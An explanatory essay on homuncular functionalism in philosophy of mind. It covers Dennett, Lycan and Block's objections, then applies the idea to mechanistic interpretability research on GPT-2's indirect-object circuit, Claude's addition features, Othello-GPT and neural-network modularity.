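# Homuncular Functionalism and the Explanation of AI Systems by Ever Simpler Parts

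## How a mind can be explained by parts less intelligent than itself

Homuncular functionalism is the view in philosophy of mind that a mind is a hierarchy of parts, each simpler than the whole it helps to explain, ending in parts that need no intelligence. "Homunculus" is Latin for "little man"; here it means a part of a mind described as if it were a small agent with a job to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out this way of explaining the mind in *Brainstorms* (1978), and the philosopher William Lycan named it and made it the basis of a theory of mind in *Consciousness* (1987).

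Dennett modelled the strategy on the way programmers designed artificial intelligence in the 1970s, when they wrote the parts of a system themselves. Most AI systems today are instead neural networks, which are programs made of many simple numerical units and the connections between them. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of these connections until the outputs are good. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Nobody decides in advance what each part of such a system will do, so researchers have to find out afterwards. Many of them reason much as Dennett did, without mentioning him or Lycan.

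The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines the broader doctrine of functionalism as the view that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. That role, or function, consists of the state's causes and effects. In the encyclopedia's deliberately crude example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire for the pain to stop. Any creature with a state in that role can be in pain, whether the state occurs in nerve cells or silicon chips.

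### The regress

Light from a tree forms an image on the retina, and signals travel from there to the brain. Adding a viewer inside the head that looks at the result doesn't explain seeing, because the viewer's own seeing would also need explaining. As Nizami (2017) points out in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, the viewer would need something like eyes to inspect the nerve signals and a brain to remember them, that brain would need its own viewer, and so on without end. Descartes had already warned against the idea of an inner viewer.

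Philosophers use the term "homunculus fallacy" for the mistake of explaining an ability by positing an inner agent that already has it. For example, explaining sight by an inner viewer who can already see leaves sight unexplained. Explaining that viewer's sight by a second viewer, and so on, produces an endless series, but the explanation has already failed with the first viewer.

Behaviourist psychologists took a drastic approach to avoiding the need for an inner reader. Their theories mentioned only stimuli and responses, so there were no inner pictures or messages for anyone to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the attractions of behaviourism. But behaviour depends on several mental states at once. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. In the encyclopedia's example, a man who likes singing in the rain leaves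 his umbrella at home. Once psychologists let beliefs and desires back in as causes of behaviour, they again had to explain what inside the head uses them.

### From the little man to the adding machine

The psychologist Fred Attneave took a first step in 1961. He argued, in words quoted by Nizami, that a regress threatens "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". If part of the work of seeing, such as picking out edges, happens outside the inner viewer, the viewer has less to do. It can even contain a smaller viewer, and that one a smaller viewer still, provided that each performs only some of the functions of the one that contains it. If the list of functions is finite, the series must end. Attneave also proposed that for any given behaviour at least one neuron "decides", based on activity elsewhere, whether to start it.

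Nizami thinks that Attneave's solution fails, and that Dennett's later version fails with it. One of Nizami's arguments is that if every controller hands over most of its work to the controller inside it, each ends up controlling a single function, and the idea of a controller no longer makes sense. That looks more like a description of Attneave's solution than a refutation of it, since Attneave wanted to leave each homunculus with very little to do. Nizami also objects that neurons do not sit inside other neurons. But one job can be part of another without one neuron being inside another, as Nizami's own comparison with the ranks of an army shows. Attneave's account is weaker on the neuron that "decides", because it puts the word in quotation marks without explaining how the neuron decides.

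Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, defended the homunculus as a temporary part of an explanation. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), he imagined a little man in the head who ties our shoes by looking up the instructions in a book and carrying them out one at a time. One objection is that this explains nothing, because the man has to know how to follow instructions. Fodor replied that the explanation lies in the instructions, which break shoe-tying into steps. The man is only "a representative pro tem", a stand-in for mechanisms that psychologists cannot yet describe, and including him makes their ignorance explicit. The theorist still has to replace him with instructions that mention no unexplained mental process.

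Dennett proposed a procedure for explaining an intelligent system by its less intelligent parts. It starts from the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. A person playing chess against a computer takes this stance when reasoning that the machine wants to protect its queen. The programmer in *Brainstorms* starts from the same kind of description, aiming to build a computer that understands questions in English. The first design divides the computer into subsystems and describes their jobs in equally mental language, as "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like". Dennett calls these homunculi. The programmer then divides each of them into smaller and, more importantly, less clever ones, until the only homunculi left just add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers when told to, which a machine can do. *The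 Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes the passage more fully, including Dennett's remark that by this point describing the parts as people has more or less stopped being useful. To discharge a homunculus, in Dennett's term, is to replace it with a process that can be described without mental words. Thirty years later, in *Competition in the brain* (2008), Dennett still thought this account "basically right", apart from the suggestion that neurons cooperate like members of an orderly committee.

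This procedure depends on three conditions. The abilities of the parts must differ from the ability they are meant to explain, they must be simpler than it, and the division must continue, level after level, until no part needs any intelligence. Figdor states these conditions most plainly in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, but rejects them because other sciences often credit a whole and its parts with the same activity. Without the first condition, a theorist could again explain seeing by positing an inner viewer who sees. Without the second, a theorist could explain how people play chess by positing an inner mathematician who calculates the best move, which is a different ability but needs at least as much explanation. A theorist who stops dividing too early has made progress, but the remaining parts still have some intelligence that needs explaining.

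### An example: finding the largest number

The following example, which is invented rather than taken from Dennett or Lycan, shows the whole procedure on a task small enough to check by hand. The ability to be explained is choosing the largest of four numbers: 7, 3, 9 and 5.

At the top, one homunculus, a chooser, looks at all four numbers and picks 9. So far this explains nothing. The first division replaces the chooser with three comparers in a knockout tournament, each of whom handles only two numbers. One receives 7 and 3 and passes on the 7. Another receives 5 and 9 and passes on the 9. The last receives the two winners and passes on the 9.

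A comparer still seems to know something about size, so we divide it into simpler parts too. In four-digit binary, the places stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1. The comparer goes through the two numbers from the left and stops at the first place where the digits differ. The number with a 1 in that place is larger. This works because a 1 in any place is worth more than all the places to its right combined. For example, 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1.

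| Match | In binary | Digits first differ in | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0111 and 0011 | the second place | 7 |
| 9 and 5 | 1001 and 0101 | the first place | 9 |
| 9 and 7 | 1001 and 0111 | the first place | 9 |

The remaining task is to compare two digits, which can be done by a logic gate, a small circuit whose output depends in a fixed way on its inputs. This gate gives a 1 when its first input is 1 and its second is 0, and otherwise gives a 0. A copy of the gate with the inputs swapped covers the opposite case. If both gates give 0, the digits are equal and the comparison moves one place to the right. An engineer can describe all of this in terms of voltages, without saying that the gate knows which digit is larger, so no homunculus is left in the explanation.

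None of the parts can choose the largest of four numbers. That ability comes from how they are arranged, so most of the explanation is in the tournament and the left-to-right rule. At first, the example only barely meets the requirement that the parts' abilities differ from the whole's, because picking the larger of two numbers is a narrower version of picking the largest of four. The similarity disappears one level down, at the gates. The example is also an easy one, because "largest" has an exact definition that involves nothing mental, so there was never any doubt that a machine could do the job. Understanding a question in English has no such definition, and for abilities like that, Dennett's procedure is a research plan that nobody can guarantee will succeed.

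The task can be divided in more than one way. A different machine could go through the list once, keeping the largest number so far and replacing it whenever it finds a larger one. It would give the same answers with different parts. Dennett accepts this for minds too. Gessell and De Brigard explain that two systems can share a belief, as seen from the intentional stance, while their inner workings differ. So we can't tell how a system is divided from its ability alone, and have to examine its inner workings.

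Dennett recommended starting from a mental ability and working down to simpler parts, rather than starting from a basic unit and building up. He thought the behaviourists had picked the wrong unit, the link between stimulus and response. Nerve signals might be the right one, but there were too many of them, and their interactions were too complicated to follow deeper inside the brain than its edges, where signals come in from the senses and go out to the muscles.

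Some critics object to using psychological words for parts of a mind. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that words such as "see" and "decide" make sense only of a whole animal, so it is nonsense to apply them to brain areas. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. According to *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014), Dennett defends taking the intentional stance towards the brain, with attributions that get simpler and simpler. On his view, a part does a diluted version of deciding, which he half-jokingly labels "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo". This is a fair answer where someone can finish dividing the system into simpler parts, as with the comparers above, where the description of the gates made the word "compares" unnecessary. Where nobody has finished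 the division, "decides" may hide the very thing that needs explaining, and Bennett and Hacker's suspicion is healthy.

### Lycan's theory of what a mind is

As described so far, homuncular functionalism is a method. Ned Block (2007), an American philosopher and a leading critic of functionalism, distinguishes functionalism as a way of explaining behaviour from functionalism as a theory of what mental states are. One can accept Dennett's procedure as good advice for psychologists without having a view on what a pain is. Lycan offers a theory of mental states in *Consciousness* (1987, paperback 1995). He holds that people are "functionally organized information-processing systems" with no non-physical parts or properties, and that being in a mental state is having something going on at the right place in that organisation. The organisation he has in mind is the one already described. In a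 1991 chapter on connectionism, the study of minds through neural networks, Lycan calls the members of the team "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person they make up (quoted in Figdor).

Lycan also rejects the older functionalism's single division between function and structure. Functionalists of the 1960s often compared the mind to a program and the brain to the computer that runs it, which suggests one line with function above it and physical structure below. Lycan sees many levels and no privileged line. The logic gates in the example are mere structure to someone studying the tournament, but to an electrical engineer a gate is a function that transistors or relays can carry out. A transistor in turn has a job that different materials can do. A brain has similar layers, from groups of neurons through single cells to the molecules inside them. If Lycan is right,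 no single level separates psychology from mere machinery, and the parts become gradually less mental at lower levels.

The other change is to the meaning of "function". The encyclopedia defines a function as only a causal role, but Lycan means a purpose, which natural selection supplies in living things. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its purpose is to pump, because animals have hearts as a result of their ancestors' hearts pumping. A heart that stops pumping still has that purpose and is failing at it, but a list of causes and effects would not identify this as a failure. Lycan also needs purposes to answer an objection that Block published in 1978.

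### Block's crowd

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argues against the version of functionalism that identifies mental states with the states of a machine table, a list of rules of the form "in this state, given this input, produce that output and go into that state". He illustrates such a table with a machine that sells a Coke for a dime. The machine has two states. In the first, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces nothing and puts the machine into the second state. In the second, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either way the machine returns to the first state. Four people could run the machine by following one of these four rules each, and none of them would need to understand selling drinks.

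Suppose that a much longer table describes a human being. Block imagines a body that looks like yours, with a hollow head full of little men. Lights on the wall show sensory input, buttons work the muscles, and a card on a board shows the current state. Each man follows one rule. For example, when the card reads G and a certain light goes on, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to M. In a larger version, the government of China gives a billion citizens two-way radios, which they use to run an artificial body for one hour while satellites display the current state. The body behaves as you would, because the system has your functional organisation.

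Block finds it hard to believe that this system feels anything. If it is in the state that the theory identifies with pain but feels no pain, then pain is not that state. Block concedes that intuitions about minds are unreliable and that a lump of grey tissue does not look capable of feeling either. But we know from our own case that brains can have feelings, and we have no such knowledge of crowds. Its makers also designed the crowd's body to imitate us, which explains its screaming and wincing better than pain does. Dennett accepts the conclusion Block finds absurd, that such a system would have a mind.

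One quick way to avoid the problem is to rule that nothing can feel pain if its parts have minds of their own. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed a similar condition, and Block argues against it with an example. He imagines creatures smaller than electrons who fly tiny spaceships in fleets that behave exactly like carbon and oxygen atoms. A traveller who eats and breathes this matter for a few years will come to consist mostly of crewed spaceships. The condition implies that the traveller has stopped feeling pain, which seems wrong.

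Lycan answers that the crowd lacks the right purposes. He holds that a system has a mind only if its parts do what they exist to do for that system, as a heart does in an animal, and that matching the pattern of causes and effects is not enough. The citizens match the pattern for an hour, but natural selection did not put them in those posts, and their work with the radios does not keep any organism alive. This condition is better than Putnam's rule because it does not depend on whether the parts have minds, so it seems to give the right result for the traveller, whose nerves still do what nerves are for. Block's own remark that the crowd's makers built it to imitate gives Lycan some support, since it suggests that we consider what a system is for when we judge whether it is in pain.

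But this answer creates a problem for a newly made, cell-for-cell duplicate of a person, which Block mentions in passing to point out that it could not remember events it never lived through. If purposes come only from a history of selection, the duplicate's nerves have none, so on Lycan's condition it could not feel pain either, which is much harder to accept than its lack of memories. If a designer's intentions could also supply purposes, a duplicate that somebody made deliberately could meet the condition. But the officials in Block's story have intentions too, so the crowd may then meet it as well.

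None of this casts doubt on the explanation of intelligence. Block grants that the little men, despite their dull tasks, jointly produce everything the body does, and anyone who had the complete table could say why it answered a question as it did. Dividing the work into simple jobs therefore fully explains the body's behaviour. Feeling is harder to explain this way. One can split pain into detecting damage, wanting to pull away and worrying afterwards, and give each job to simpler parts. But Block and Lycan disagree about whether something that does all these jobs must also feel pain, and splitting the jobs further does not settle the question.

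Lycan concedes part of this. *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism*, a summary on the website of the American television series Closer to Truth, reports his view that the gap between physical description and felt experience is not unique to consciousness. Many facts that depend on a point of view resist explanation in the same way, unless one first grants that two descriptions refer to the same thing. If he is right, the gap is not evidence against his theory, but a more detailed account of the parts also won't persuade someone who doubts that pain is a matter of organisation.

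## Interpreting a neural network as a team of simple parts

Dennett's programmer invented the homunculi and so knew their jobs, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability have to discover the jobs of a trained network's parts by looking for the internal processes that cause its behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as guided by the belief that trained networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, though its researchers do not yet share a formal definition of such a description.

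Researchers understand the smallest parts of a neural network, which only do arithmetic. They lack an account of the levels between those parts and the network's overall behavior. Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function, but the formula would be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular case.

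### A circuit in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is a language model from 2019 with about 117 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Twelve layers update these lists in turn. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A head computes a "query" from one token's list and compares it with a "key" from each earlier token's list. It then adds information from the earlier tokens to the later token's list, giving more weight to better matches. When researchers write that a head "attends" to a word, they mean only that the head gives that word a large weight.

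A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable task. Researchers test whether a component matters by disabling it and seeing which abilities disappear. This method is called ablation, and it is similar to how neuroscientists learn from injuries to particular areas of the brain.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study that became a standard example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind one small ability of GPT-2 Small, completing sentences such as "After John and Mary went shopping, John gave some milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. In 100,000 sentences of this kind, with random names, places and objects, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task can be done by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and writing down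 the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out roughly this procedure.

| Class of head | Job in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", records where the first one was |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Uses that copy to register the repetition by a second route |
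| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers stop working |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. At each step they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the output one head passed to later parts with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If this made the model worse at telling John from Mary, that route carried information the model needed. They found the name movers first, then the heads that steer the name movers, then the heads that supply those with information. They also checked each job separately. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs more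 than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To test the whole circuit, they disabled every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps what the rest of the network needs to run normally. They measured success by how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's. In the full model this gap averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The circuit alone kept 87% of the gap, enough to make the right name about 22 times as probable.

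Disabling all the name movers at once reduced the gap by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. An ability can therefore survive the loss of a part that normally produces it, and a researcher who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether both were affected in the same way. They were when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a search for combinations that affected the two differently found some where their gaps differed by up to 3.09, so the circuit leaves out something important. The study also did not examine the network's other main components, which process one token at a time, although the model can't do the task without them.

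Wang and colleagues do not mention Dennett, but their explanation takes the form he recommended. No single head can complete the sentence, and each has a narrower job than the whole model. The name mover comes closest to being fully discharged, since "attends to a name and copies it" translates into matrix arithmetic that anyone can inspect. The S-inhibition heads are further from it, because the researchers know what these heads do to the name movers but admit that they do not understand why the heads attend where they do. For now, "inhibition" is a placeholder, like Fodor's little man with the book of instructions. Researchers still use the task to test new methods, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because they can compare their results with the known circuit.

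### How a larger model adds

In larger models, researchers often look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, rather than recalling a memorised answer or following the method children learn at school. One process produced a rough estimate, near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

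Neither process can add on its own, so this is a real division of the ability. It also saves memory, since a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100. The researchers found the same last-digit feature active in text that contained no explicit sums. In one journal citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature for "6 and 9" with the one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the table of last digits implies.

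When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. It probably learned to answer this way from human explanations in its training data, so a system's own description may reveal little about its parts. The researchers' description is also incomplete. Anthropic reported that even on short prompts its method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words.

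### Why philosophers want to look inside

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by working out its functional organisation, meaning what each part does and how the parts work together. Their main reason is safety, since nobody can test a system on every input it might meet. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Researchers who looked inside the model found units that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

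In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) divides this kind of research into three activities. Decomposition splits a behaviour into smaller tasks or a system into parts. Localisation shows which part performs which task. Recomposition puts the findings back together in a working model. Rabiza, like Kästner and Crook, illustrates these activities with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which a team including Chris Olah found a circuit for detecting curves. The circuit involves about 50,000 adjustable numbers across five layers, but its plan is simple. Edge-like filters feed line detectors, and lines and early curves combine into curves. One of the researchers then set the numbers in an empty network by hand to follow the same plan, and the handmade detectors responded very much like the trained ones. This is better evidence of understanding than ablation provides,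 because building a working machine usually requires understanding it, while breaking one does not.

Rabiza holds that the division of a system stops at parts that a particular science treats as unproblematic, and Kästner and Crook add that a fairly abstract description is often enough. This is sensible for an engineer who wants to prevent a failure. Dennett's standard is stricter, because a part can be unproblematic to a whole profession and still need intelligence. For example, an interpretability researcher might stop at a feature that "recognises legal language", but this is the sort of ability that Dennett wanted to explain. Researchers also have to choose the right parts, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers.

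*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) gives a more philosophical reason to look inside a system, arguing that behaviour alone cannot show that it is intelligent because it matters how the system does the task. The paper responds to Microsoft researchers who in 2023 gave GPT-4 a wide range of new problems and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Psychologists can draw conclusions from a child's performance on such tests because they already know that children's brains work much like adults' brains, but nobody has that background knowledge about a language model.

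In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that shows what could go wrong. Suppose that a conversation has a maximum length and a finite number of sensible next sentences at each point. Programmers could then, in principle, store every sensible conversation in a table. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. Even with only ten options at each of twenty turns, the table would hold a hundred billion billion conversations. But the machine would talk as well as a person just by looking up replies.

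The lookup machine copies only conversations, whereas the rules followed by Block's crowd of little men copy the organisation of a human mind. The machine's parts are as simple as Dennett requires, but they don't divide up the work of thinking of a good reply, because the programmers did all of that work when they wrote the table. To explain the machine's good replies, we therefore have to explain how the programmers thought of them.

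No real language model is such a machine, but any single answer may have been memorised. Millière and Buckner recommend treating memorisation as the default explanation until the evidence rules it out, though they argue that it cannot account for everything these models do. Grzankowski also gives a more practical example, in which two models reject every Hispanic mortgage applicant. One responds to a strange and financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic, while the other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. A bank should shut down both, but only the second implements bigotry, and no one could tell which was which from the list of rejected applicants.

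*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects to drawing such a sharp contrast between behaviour and inner workings, and names Grzankowski as someone who does so. It rightly points out that scientists need behavioural evidence to guess at a mechanism. New behavioural tests can also expose a mechanism's weaknesses. But this doesn't show that behaviour is enough, since Block designed his machine to pass any conversational test.

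### Explaining an ability and explaining it away

Grzankowski concludes that the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to find the indirect object is "a dumb process" that shows no linguistic competence. The circuit only looks for a name that occurs twice, whereas a competent speaker might use the grammar of the sentence, or the knowledge that people don't usually give things to themselves.

If Dennett is right, every competence is ultimately made up of dumb processes, so finding them in a system does not by itself show that it lacks the competence. If it did, the discovery of neurons would prove that nobody understands English. Grzankowski does not discuss Dennett's view, but the verdict is compatible with that view if the verdict is about the first division of the task rather than the last. A system that understood the sentence would also have mindless parts at the bottom, but at some higher level it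 would have parts that keep track of who is giving and who is receiving. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has no such parts at any level.

Two cases show the difference between explaining an ability and explaining it away. The earlier knockout tournament still picks the largest number after we have described every logic gate, so the description explains the ability. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Investigators found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, and that he was reacting to people's unintended cues. This explained away his apparent ability, because it accounted for the tapping without any arithmetic.

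In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out two conditions for explaining away a mental ability in a language model. The proposed explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and it must be the better explanation. The common remark that a language model is "just" multiplying matrices fails the first condition, because a description of a person's neurons does not normally compete with a description of their beliefs. Saying that the model is "just predicting the next word" has the further weakness that it fits any output, so we can't use it to predict what the model will get wrong.

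The explanation of the GPT-2 circuit does better on both counts. "It crosses out the repeated name" and "it works out who receives the milk" lead to different predictions for some sentences, and Wang and colleagues tested the model on sentences of that kind. In one example, John and Mary go to a store, a second sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and a third breaks off as John is giving milk to somebody. Anyone who understands giving still expects "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so a rule that crosses out the repeated name can't pick between them. GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. When the added sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

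These errors support Grzankowski's verdict on the circuit. Grzankowski and colleagues rightly warn against reading too much into isolated failures, since people make predictable mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer without noticing that it was Noah's ark. But here the researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism before they saw it, which is much stronger evidence than a mistake noticed by chance. The model still preferred the right name in 77% of the sentences, where the rule gives no answer. Something else in the network must be helping, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to know what. So the circuit shows no grasp of giving, but it would be premature to conclude the same about the whole model.

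Grzankowski's more hopeful example is a network that plays the board game Othello. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small relative of GPT on lists of moves, written as positions such as "E3", until it could predict legal next moves. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. The researchers found patterns of activity in the network that matched the state of each square, which suggests that it had learned more than which moves tend to follow which. When they altered the pattern for a chosen square as the network ran, its predictions changed to suit the altered board, so the patterns helped determine the predictions. A later study found that the network records squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" rather than as black or white.

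The Othello network is as mechanical as GPT-2 Small, but one of its intermediate parts keeps track of the board, as a description of playing Othello would lead us to expect. Further research might show how simpler parts do the tracking, which would explain it without showing it to be unreal. Grzankowski calls the tracking a real spark of intelligence, arguing that training made the network use the pattern because of what it represents. His criterion is stricter than the intentional stance. As Grzankowski and colleagues describe Dennett's position, talk of beliefs is justified wherever it predicts well, and on that test alone Block's lookup machine would have beliefs. Dennett's method of dividing a mind into parts is more demanding than his test for belief, because it would show at once that nothing in the machine works out what to say.

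## Whether neural networks have separable parts

Dennett's strategy requires parts with distinct jobs, and a trained network may not have them, because training improves the network's outputs whether or not this produces a clear division of labour.

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, gave the usual account of what it takes for a complex system to have parts. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its components and weak between them. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, restates Simon's two conditions, which are that each component behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their combined effect in the long run. Simon's own example was a building with well-insulated rooms. The air in each room soon reaches an even temperature regardless of conditions in the other rooms, but the room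 takes many hours to drift towards its neighbours' temperature. An engineer can therefore study one room at a time and add the slow exchange of heat later.

Schierwagen thinks brains are too integrated to be explained by taking them apart, and that cognitive science should stop assuming minds can be explained that way. Around 1970, the biologist Richard Levins argued that when parts have evolved together, it may be hard even to say what the parts are. The same worry applies to neural networks, because their parts have been trained together.

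But Schierwagen's argument sets the standard too high. It requires that each component's properties be independent of everything around it, and that the whole's ability be the sum of the components' abilities. The knockout tournament for finding the largest number fails both tests, since the last comparer depends on the other two and the ability comes from how the comparers are arranged. The explanation requires only that each comparer's job stay the same whatever numbers the others pass on.

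The strategy would fail for a network if no way of dividing it, at any level, gave parts with stable jobs of this kind. If only its neurons lack stable jobs, neurons were the wrong choice of parts. Experiments that look for separable parts in networks bear on homuncular functionalism, although researchers do not present them as tests of it.

### The connectionist challenge

Philosophers met this problem in the 1980s in an influential version of connectionism called parallel distributed processing, or PDP. According to Plunkett's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1988), PDP assumes that the components of human information processing are highly interactive and that knowledge is spread throughout the system. A PDP model represents the concept of a dog as a pattern across many units, which also take part in other patterns, whereas other connectionist models might use a single unit for the concept.

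Strong interaction threatens homunculi more than diffuse knowledge does, because near-decomposability limits how strongly parts interact, whereas two jobs can be spread over the same units and still be separate. Lycan took up the challenge in the chapter *Homuncular functionalism meets PDP* (1991). His description of a team of less talented members dates from the same year, so connectionism had not persuaded him to give up the view.

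### From neurons to directions

Early research on image-recognition networks suggested that single neurons might make good parts, because some seemed to respond to one thing, such as red or a vertical edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recounts that this picture became doubtful as networks grew. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one feature often involves many neurons. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns, an arrangement called superposition. Dennett expected something similar in brains, which he said probably contain much "multiple, superimposed functionality" (quoted in Schierwagen).

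Another reason layers are poor parts is that the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary runs through several layers, each of which also does other work.

Researchers look for a network's parts among directions in activation space. If we treat each neuron's activation as a coordinate, the state of the network at one moment is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, so a part defined by a direction can involve every neuron and share each one with other parts.

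In an invented example, two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, written (3, 1). The rest of the network uses their sum, 4, for one function and their difference, 2, for another. Silencing a neuron means setting its activation to 0. Removing the direction (1, 1) means subtracting the neurons' average activation, 2, from each, which leaves (1, −1).

| Intervention | Activations | Sum | Difference |
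|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Silence the first neuron | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Silence the second neuron | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the direction (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

Removing directions could eliminate either function without changing the other, but someone who silenced one neuron at a time would conclude that the two cannot be separated.

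These two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes is enough to separate the functions. Other cases need axes that are not at right angles. Suppose the functions depend on the sum, 4, and on the first neuron alone, 3. Removing the component along (1, 1) now disturbs both, since it also reduces the first neuron from 3 to 1. But subtracting 4 from the second neuron gives (3, −3), which reduces the sum to 0 and leaves the first neuron unchanged. Moving 3 from the first neuron to the second gives (0, 4), which reduces the first neuron to 0 and leaves the sum unchanged.

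### Three kinds of modularity

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) define three kinds of modularity that match these cases. A network has unit-level modularity if different functions use different neurons, orthogonal modularity if rotating the axes separates the functions, and linear modularity if they can be separated by axes that need not be perpendicular, with a limit on how far the axes may distort the space. Each definition is looser than the one before, so a network that meets one also meets the later ones.

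Saha and colleagues use a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one place impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second place does the opposite. Their score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. A perfect separation scores close to 1, and they count negative results as 0.

Researchers trained small networks of 256 units on eleven tasks and compared two of the tasks that have nothing in common. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus function to turn a unit's inputs into its activation, and others used tanh.

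| Kind of modularity | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In 2019, other researchers examined the neurons of tanh networks and concluded that the networks had no modular structure. The new scores suggest that neurons were the wrong parts to examine.

Slanted axes are so flexible that the method might create the separation it is meant to detect. Saha and colleagues tested this on ten networks that judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. The fitted axes scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random axes with the same amount of distortion and 0.01 for axes fitted to shuffled answers. The 0.26 is best compared with about 0.37, the score for reducing one task to guesswork without affecting the other, because these networks were right about 87% of the time and guessing would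 be right half the time.

In the same networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion quite well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Information can lie along a direction that the network hardly depends on, so finding information there does not establish that the direction is a working part.

Some pairs of tasks showed little or no separation. Judging which of two stimuli is stronger and making the same judgement after a delay scored at most 0.05 in softplus networks and 0 in tanh networks. This result is compatible with separable parts, and a homuncular explanation predicts it. The natural division is into a comparer, which both tasks need, and a memory, which only the delayed task needs. Damage to the comparer would impair both tasks, so there could be no double dissociation even if the comparer and the memory were perfectly separate.

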